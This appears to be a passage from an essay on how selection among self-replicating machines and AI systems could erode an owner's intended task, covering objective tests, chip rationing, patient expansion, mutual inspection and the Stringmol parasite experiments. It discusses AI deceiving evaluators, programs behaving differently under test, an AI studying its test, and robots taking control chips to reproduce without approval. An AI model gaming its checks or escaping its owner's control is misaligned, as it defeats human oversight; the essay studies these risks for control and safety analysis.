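In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry questions whether deception leads to more copies of a language model. He observes that a moth with a deceptive wing pattern leaves more offspring if the pattern works, whereas a deployed model's future copies don't depend on how well it deceives anyone. This fairly describes a single conversation with a finished model. Over several releases, however, deception can affect copying, because developers who see that users like a model may reuse the training methods behind it. Harris assumes this connection in his model without measuring it, and its strength remains an empirical question.

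### An objective test

Harris suggests that people could reduce the risk by tying reproduction to purely objective criteria. A program would get computing power according to its performance on a well-defined computational task, so no evaluator would need to form an opinion of the program. This removes d from the sum, as long as the program cannot interfere with the scoring.

Evidence from other replicators supports the idea that people who control the copying can keep a task in place, at least when the task is narrow. In Avida, rewarding correct logic operations reliably preserved them, and bacteria kept making mevalonic acid for 95 generations when a sensor for the acid controlled their growth. A computer can check a logic operation perfectly, and the sensor measured the acid almost directly.

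Even objective measurements leave out whatever the designer forgot to measure. Suppose an owner gives copies to the desalination plants that pump the most water through a meter. The meter counts sea water as well as fresh water, so a plant that skips the desalting has more energy for pumping and so gets more copies. A salt sensor would catch this but would miss other problems, such as poisonous metals in the water. The simulated programs that behaved differently under test show that even a perfect check covers only the time when it is running.

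Many valuable tasks also have no complete test. A program can verify that a proof follows from its axioms, but nobody has a formula for good medical advice. An owner who replaces doctors' judgement with a measurable substitute avoids the risk that the doctors will be deceived, but the substitute may be a poor measure of good advice. Choosing the test also requires human judgement.

Rare disasters are another limit. Harris considers cases in which usefulness is correlated with fitness but not fully determined by it. If the harm a program can do is bounded, average usefulness approaches the value that goes with maximum fitness. Without that bound, a catastrophe can happen even as fitness reaches its maximum. For example, if the share of badly designed programs halves each generation while the damage each one does triples, almost all programs will soon be excellent, yet the average damage will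 grow by half every generation.

Harris calls his conclusion provisional. The programs in his model do not communicate, and they cannot change how they design successors in response to what people or other programs do. A real AI system might study the test before designing its successor, and the model cannot show how well objective criteria would work in that case.

### Robots from a central plant

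People might find it easier to control reproduction in physical robots than in software, because a robot needs a body. *Robot Evolution* (2021), an article on the ethics of evolving robots, explains that control would matter long before such robots became very intelligent, because robots with the intelligence of animals could do significant harm simply through their physical features. They could also make up for limited individual ability by cooperating, as ants and wasps do.

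Under central control, all robots would come from a plant where people decide which designs to make. Robots that neglected their task could not multiply in the field, however much effort they saved. The drawback is slow growth, which led Ellery and Eiben to reject such a plant for the Moon. A plant making 1,000 machines a year would need 2,000 years to build the two million in their plan.

As a compromise, the owner could let the robots build everything except one part. If each robot needed a 10-gram control chip that only the owner could make, the chips for a million robots would weigh ten tonnes, and the robots could make the rest of each robot from local materials. Their numbers could double in each generation as long as the owner supplied enough chips. A robot without a chip could not work or reproduce, so the owner could reserve chips for designs that had done their task.

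Copying errors are very unlikely to give a robot the ability to make chips, but they might lead it to take chips from other machines. A robot that took them from broken machines could build copies that the owner never approved, and one that took them from working machines could spread even faster. Unless the owner tied each chip to a single body, the robots' numbers would again depend on what they could gather.

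## Whether the machines could protect their own purpose

An owner cannot ration chips for machines that have escaped or that work around another star, so any protection has to come from the machines themselves. Engineers could build it into the design, or the machines could be capable of planning and of dealing with those that neglect the task.

### Linking the task to the copying

The simplest protection requires no planning. Suppose a seashore plant needs fresh water to build a copy and can get it only from its own desalination unit. A plant with a broken unit leaves no offspring, so selection removes the fault.

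This link protects only the part of the task that copying uses, so it protects the unit but not the owner's supply. If a copy takes one litre and the owner expects another 99 litres in the same time, a plant that closes its valve after the first litre saves nearly as much effort as one that produces nothing, and it still reproduces. Similarly, the bacteria with *murI* behind their production genes lost production through mutations that left *murI* working.

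### Copying first and working later

In the model of workers and idlers, workers fall behind because they put a tenth of their effort into the task from the first day. A machine that could plan, and whose goal was a large supply of fresh water, might calculate that a million plants would make far more water than one. It would then copy itself first and desalinate later. Until it switched, its line would grow at the full rate r, like an idler's.

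The AI researcher Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, argues more generally that anyone who cares about the distant future has reason to survive, gather resources and defend them, whatever they eventually want to do with them. If one person wants to fill the universe with happy people and a rival wants to fill it with copies of himself, the first will not start making people happy while the rival takes everything. Both will expand first, so selection gives the rival little advantage.

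According to Christiano, selection favours patience. Suppose two investors start with the same capital and both earn 5 percent a year, but one spends 4 percent of their capital each year and the other spends 1 percent. After a century, the second has about nineteen times as much as the first, even if both want to spend the money on the same thing. Machines that make water now would similarly lose to machines that wait.

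Christiano gives two reasons why evolution on Earth has not worked this way. Animals rarely plan backwards from a distant outcome, so those that multiply do so because of drives that serve them in the short term. People also cannot reliably pass on their values. Children form their own, and a charitable foundation that grows by hiring drifts slowly towards the values of the people it can hire. He expects machines to remove both obstacles.

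A commenter on Christiano's post doubts that machines with stable long-term goals would be efficient enough to survive among simpler designs. Christiano replies that a competitor unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run, unless it first won an irreversible victory, for instance by killing everyone else. Neither measures how much effort planning takes. Planning gives a machine an advantage if it speeds up copying more than the effort slows it down, which is plausible for a probe that meets unfamiliar dangers. A seashore plant that needs only sunlight and sand might copy faster without a planner, in which case its descendants would lose both the ability to plan and the patience to pursue long-term goals.

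#### What it costs to wait

A patient machine is still at a slight disadvantage, because it has to copy the instructions for its task. If idlers double daily, then over thirty days their numbers grow about eightfold relative to workers that spend a tenth of their effort on the task. If dormant instructions slow a patient machine by one part in a million, idlers grow by only 0.002 percent relative to patient machines over the same period.

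The burden stays this small only if the machine builds its desalination unit at the end, because otherwise it spends time and materials putting an idle unit into every copy. The instructions must also be a small part of what the machine copies. A few more pages would hardly slow an interstellar probe with heavy engines and huge stores of data, but in Tierra an extra 20-instruction routine would have slowed the ancestor by about a quarter.

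There would be no fresh water on the shore on day 10, whether the plants were patient or idle, because both kinds put all their effort into copying. The argument's conclusion about how machines divide their effort therefore holds for loyal machines too, while they are expanding. But the patient plants still have their purpose and could act on it later, which the idle plants cannot.

### When the work never begins

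Patient machines need a rule for when to stop copying, and selection acts on that rule. If one line stops on day 20 and another on day 25, the second ends up with 32 times as many machines, as long as there is still room for them. A copying error that postpones the work therefore spreads, just as an error that cancels the work would.

Once the sea is full, further delay has much less benefit, but still some. If 1 percent of the plants wear out each day and the patient ones have stopped copying altogether, half of the patient plants are gone after 69 days, and any plants that still copy take their places. To keep their places, the patient plants have to keep replacing themselves while they work. They are then ordinary workers, and idlers can displace them over decades, as in the earlier example of a full sea. Patience can therefore preserve the task during the period of growth, but afterwards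 the task survives only if the machines last or something keeps idlers out of vacant places.

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Hanson (1998) examines a race with no such end. Colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up its resources and launch seeds towards other oases. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an unoccupied oasis, that technology has stopped improving, and that colonists differ in their aims and pass them on. Eventually, only colonists that travel at the highest sustainable speed remain at the front.

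Colonies at the front then have no resources to spare. If a colony's seeds founded more than one new colony on average, the colonists could launch them a little earlier, accept fewer survivors and pull ahead of the others. This continues until an average of just one seed per colony survives to found another. A line of colonies at the front that diverted a tenth of its resources to a task would then average only 0.9 successors per colony, and after 50 generations it would have shrunk to about half a percent of its original numbers.

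Hanson finds that colonists in such a wave have "infinite patience" for investments whose returns keep pace with it. It would therefore always be better for a machine to start its task later. Those that fall behind hurry after the front instead of working, because they keep the preferences their ancestors needed there, and they leave behind resources that take too long to exploit.

Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, is less bleak about the regions behind the front. The race selects only weakly against staying behind, so a line can stay competitive even if it sometimes diverts a tiny fraction of its resources at oases that are already far behind. A few colonists who stay put could develop an oasis and then repopulate its neighbours. Hanson assumes that defending a developed oasis takes far fewer resources than conquering it, so these first settlers could keep it indefinitely.

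A patient machine would do something close to this, sending its seeds onward and putting the remaining equipment to work. But Hanson describes the choices of those who stay as somewhat arbitrary, because the race does little to determine them. Settlers might desalinate water or do something else entirely. He claims only "at least a 5 percent chance" that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants in a million years.

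The effect of selection depends on the number of generations. *Space races*, a later paper on settling the universe, points out that Hanson's colonists make short journeys and so need many generations, whereas long-range settlement needs few. A forum post, *Relativistic Colonization*, summarises an argument by Armstrong and Sandberg that a single solar system could send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe would reproduce and send others to every star in its galaxy. If this took only two generations, a line that gave a tenth of its resources to a task would still leave 81 percent as many descendants as one that gave none.

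The race also has a limit, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. A probe whose extra instructions slowed it by one part in a billion would be one light year behind after travelling a billion light years, which is less than the usual distance between neighbouring stars. Without that limit, even this small handicap would eventually decide the race.

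### A purpose that nobody uses

Faults build up in the instructions for a postponed task, as they do for any task that has no effect on copying. If one copy in a thousand has a fault that disables the task, only 0.2 percent of lines lose the ability to do it after two generations. After the 10,000 generations needed to cross the galaxy in short steps, fewer than one line in 20,000 could still do it. If the rate were one copy in a million, about 99 percent of lines could still do it.

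Checking the copied description would prevent most of this loss, but it would not show whether the instructions still worked with hardware that had since changed. Machines could test this by building and running a small desalination unit once per generation. If the test took a thousandth of their effort, idlers would gain on them by about 2 percent over thirty doublings. That disadvantage is small in a short expansion but would become large over thousands of generations.

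A machine's goals can drift, just as its instructions can. Christiano expects machines to control the values of the next generation much more directly than parents can. He adds that evolution could then act on those values directly, because they would pass reliably from one generation to the next. Accurate inheritance would therefore preserve a changed goal just as well as a loyal machine's original one. In the discussion under his post, he estimates a chance of more than 50 percent, but less than 90, that people will handle the transition to machine intelligence without losing their long-term values.

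### Machines that inspect one another

A population could also defend its task by removing the machines that neglect it. Suppose that copies inspect one another and scrap any idler they find, so that each idler has a chance m per day of being scrapped. The ratio of idlers to workers then grows at the rate

rw − m.

Inspection contains the idlers only if m, the rate at which inspectors scrap them, exceeds rw, their growth advantage. If idlers double every day and the task takes a tenth of a worker's effort, rw is about 0.069 per day, so inspectors have to scrap more than about 7 percent of the idlers each day.

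| Effort the task takes | Longest average time between inspections if they detect every idler | If they detect half of the idlers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 144 days | 72 days |
| 10% | 14 days | 7 days |
| 50% | 3 days | 1.4 days |

In the full sea that loses 1 percent of its plants a day, idlers gain so slowly that one reliable inspection about every 900 days would be enough.

Inspection keeps idlers rare but does not eliminate them, because copying errors keep producing new ones. If the machines double in number every day and one copy in a thousand has such an error, removing 10 percent of idlers a day leaves about 2 idlers per hundred workers. Removing 20 percent a day leaves about one per two hundred.

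Inspectors also have to recognise an idler. This is easy if every machine is supposed to be making water, but a patient machine makes none during the expansion. To tell it from an idler, inspectors would have to read its description or make it demonstrate that it can still do the task.

Animals face the same problem with their own cells. Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes, and most do a job for the body and divide only when it needs more of them. A cell that divides when it isn't needed can leave more descendants, which may form a tumour. Many damaged cells stop dividing or destroy themselves, and immune cells kill some of those that do not. These defences hold for decades in most people, although about one in five develops cancer at some point.

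Two features of animal life help to maintain the defences: almost every tumour dies with the animal, and the animal's offspring start from a single cell. Offspring that inherit poor defences are more likely to die before they reproduce, so selection among animals opposes selection among cells. Selection among animals is weaker in old age, when most reproduction is over and cancer is most common.

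Self-reproducing machines would not automatically have this second level of selection. If every plant in a colony stopped desalinating, the colony would grow faster than its neighbours and send out more founders, unless the owner shut down whole colonies that delivered no water.

### Parasites in Stringmol

In experiments with a software world called Stringmol, defences evolved without a designer. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, filled part of a grid with programs of 65 instructions each. Each program could bind to a neighbour, copy it one instruction at a time and release the copy into an empty cell. Copying errors occasionally changed, added or removed an instruction.

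A program in this world depends on others to copy it, so copying a neighbour is work done for another program. Parasites soon appeared that neighbours could copy but that copied no others. They had lost the code for copying, which made them shorter and faster to copy. In earlier versions, where any two programs could meet, parasites could drive the whole population to extinction at any time. On the grid, about half of the 20 runs died out in the early stages, and 12 had died out before the end. The other eight lasted the full two million time steps.

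In the surviving runs, Hickinbotham and colleagues found several defences:

- **Binding.** The sites where programs attach changed so that parasites also bound to one another, which left them less time with the programs that could copy them.
- **Delay.** Before copying its partner, a program first overwrote itself with its own code. This wasted time, but it reduced the parasites' advantage. If a worker takes 60 steps to copy and a parasite 20, the parasite is three times as fast. With a fixed delay of 60 steps for both, it is only one and a half times as fast.
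- **A check on the partner.** The copying program handed control to its partner and began to copy only if the partner's code handed control back. Short parasites lacked the necessary code, so they got no copy and remained stuck in a useless reaction.

The check slowed copying. In the run the researchers studied most closely, the dominant program took 183 steps to copy one of its own kind before the check evolved and 262 afterwards. The check spread anyway because it blocked the existing parasites.

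New parasites soon got past the check. Most came from the guarded programs, through mutations that removed the copying code but kept the code for passing the check. More elaborate checks followed, and late in the run only 323 of 5,671 reactions involved parasites. With parasites this rare, faster copying again mattered more than defence, so simpler and less protected programs spread and the parasites returned.

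This is encouraging evidence that policing can evolve, but the work that programs do in Stringmol is copying. Where parasites take over, copying stops and the programs decay, which leaves room for working programs to return. Desalination plants that stopped desalinating would keep copying themselves even if they filled a whole seashore. They would not clear space for working plants, so selection would not favour inspection in the same way.

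### Who inspects the inspectors

Inspection takes effort, but it benefits every worker, including those that never inspect. If it takes 1 percent of an inspector's effort, workers that skip it gain on the inspectors at the same rate as idlers gain on workers whose task takes 1 percent of their effort. The workers that skip inspection would go from one in a million to as numerous as the inspectors in about 2,000 days.

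The removal of idlers then slows down. Suppose inspectors would scrap 20 percent of the idlers per day if every machine inspected. Once fewer than about 35 percent of the machines inspect, they scrap too few idlers to stop them from outgrowing workers, as they would without inspection. This happens about three months after the two kinds of worker are equal in number.

Inspectors could also scrap machines that do not inspect, but then something would have to check that they carry out this second duty, and so on. Comparing whole descriptions ends this regress, because each description contains the instructions for the task, for inspection and for scrapping machines that differ. If each machine compared its neighbour's description with its own, one comparison would reveal a change in any of these instructions.

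Mutual inspection is vulnerable because each inspector relies on its own copy of the description. A machine with an altered description would treat it as correct, so it would spare its own offspring and scrap unaltered machines. In a crowded sea this hardly matters, since a rare mutant has far more unaltered neighbours than offspring, and one of them will probably scrap it first. But if the mutant is the only probe to reach a new star, it founds the colony there, and every inspector in that colony has the same fault. Mutual inspection is therefore weakest during the kind of expansion in which patient machines most need it. Probes could reduce the danger by travelling in groups and comparing descriptions on arrival, but the expansion would then take more resources.

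### Machines that act as one

Copies of the same machine start with the same goals, so they could cooperate more closely than people do. A group might leave reproduction to a few members and have the rest work, as an animal's body does with its cells. No member would gain by trying to copy itself more, as long as the others could stop it.

Hanson thinks intense competition for new stars might produce cooperating lines he calls threads. The colonists in a thread keep out strangers and predators and avoid sending two seeds to the same place. Threads that perform better gradually take a larger share of the front.

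This competition among threads rewards cooperation that speeds up expansion, whether or not the task gets done. A thread whose members all agree to stop desalinating would advance faster than an equally disciplined thread whose members keep desalinating. Members who act as one protect the task from idlers in their own thread, but other threads may still drop it. Because the members are so similar, a flaw in one member's reasoning is probably present in all of them.

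A single authority over all the groups would remove that competition. Hanson imagines a strong central government that lasts a million years and keeps every colonist's character almost the same. Each colonist works to prevent deviations in its neighbours, its descendants and its own future self. If they all wanted to colonise slowly, they would. They could presumably keep a task going in the same way.

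But Hanson argues that the government would have to establish this control before rivals got away. While the centre is still growing or innovating quickly, it can send later and better-equipped forces to overrun deviant colonists. It loses this advantage once growth and innovation slow. Suppose a deviant line expands at 9 percent of the speed of light and the centre sends ships after it at 10 percent. If the line had a head start of 100 years, it would be 9 light years away when the ships left, and they would need 900 years to catch up. If both travelled at the same speed, the ships would never catch it.

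Distance is no obstacle on Earth, where a signal can reach any machine in a fraction of a second. An authority there would still need to detect hidden copying and keep its own aims from changing. If it abandoned the task, it could make the machines neglect the work as effectively as it had made them do it, and no rival would remain to replace it.
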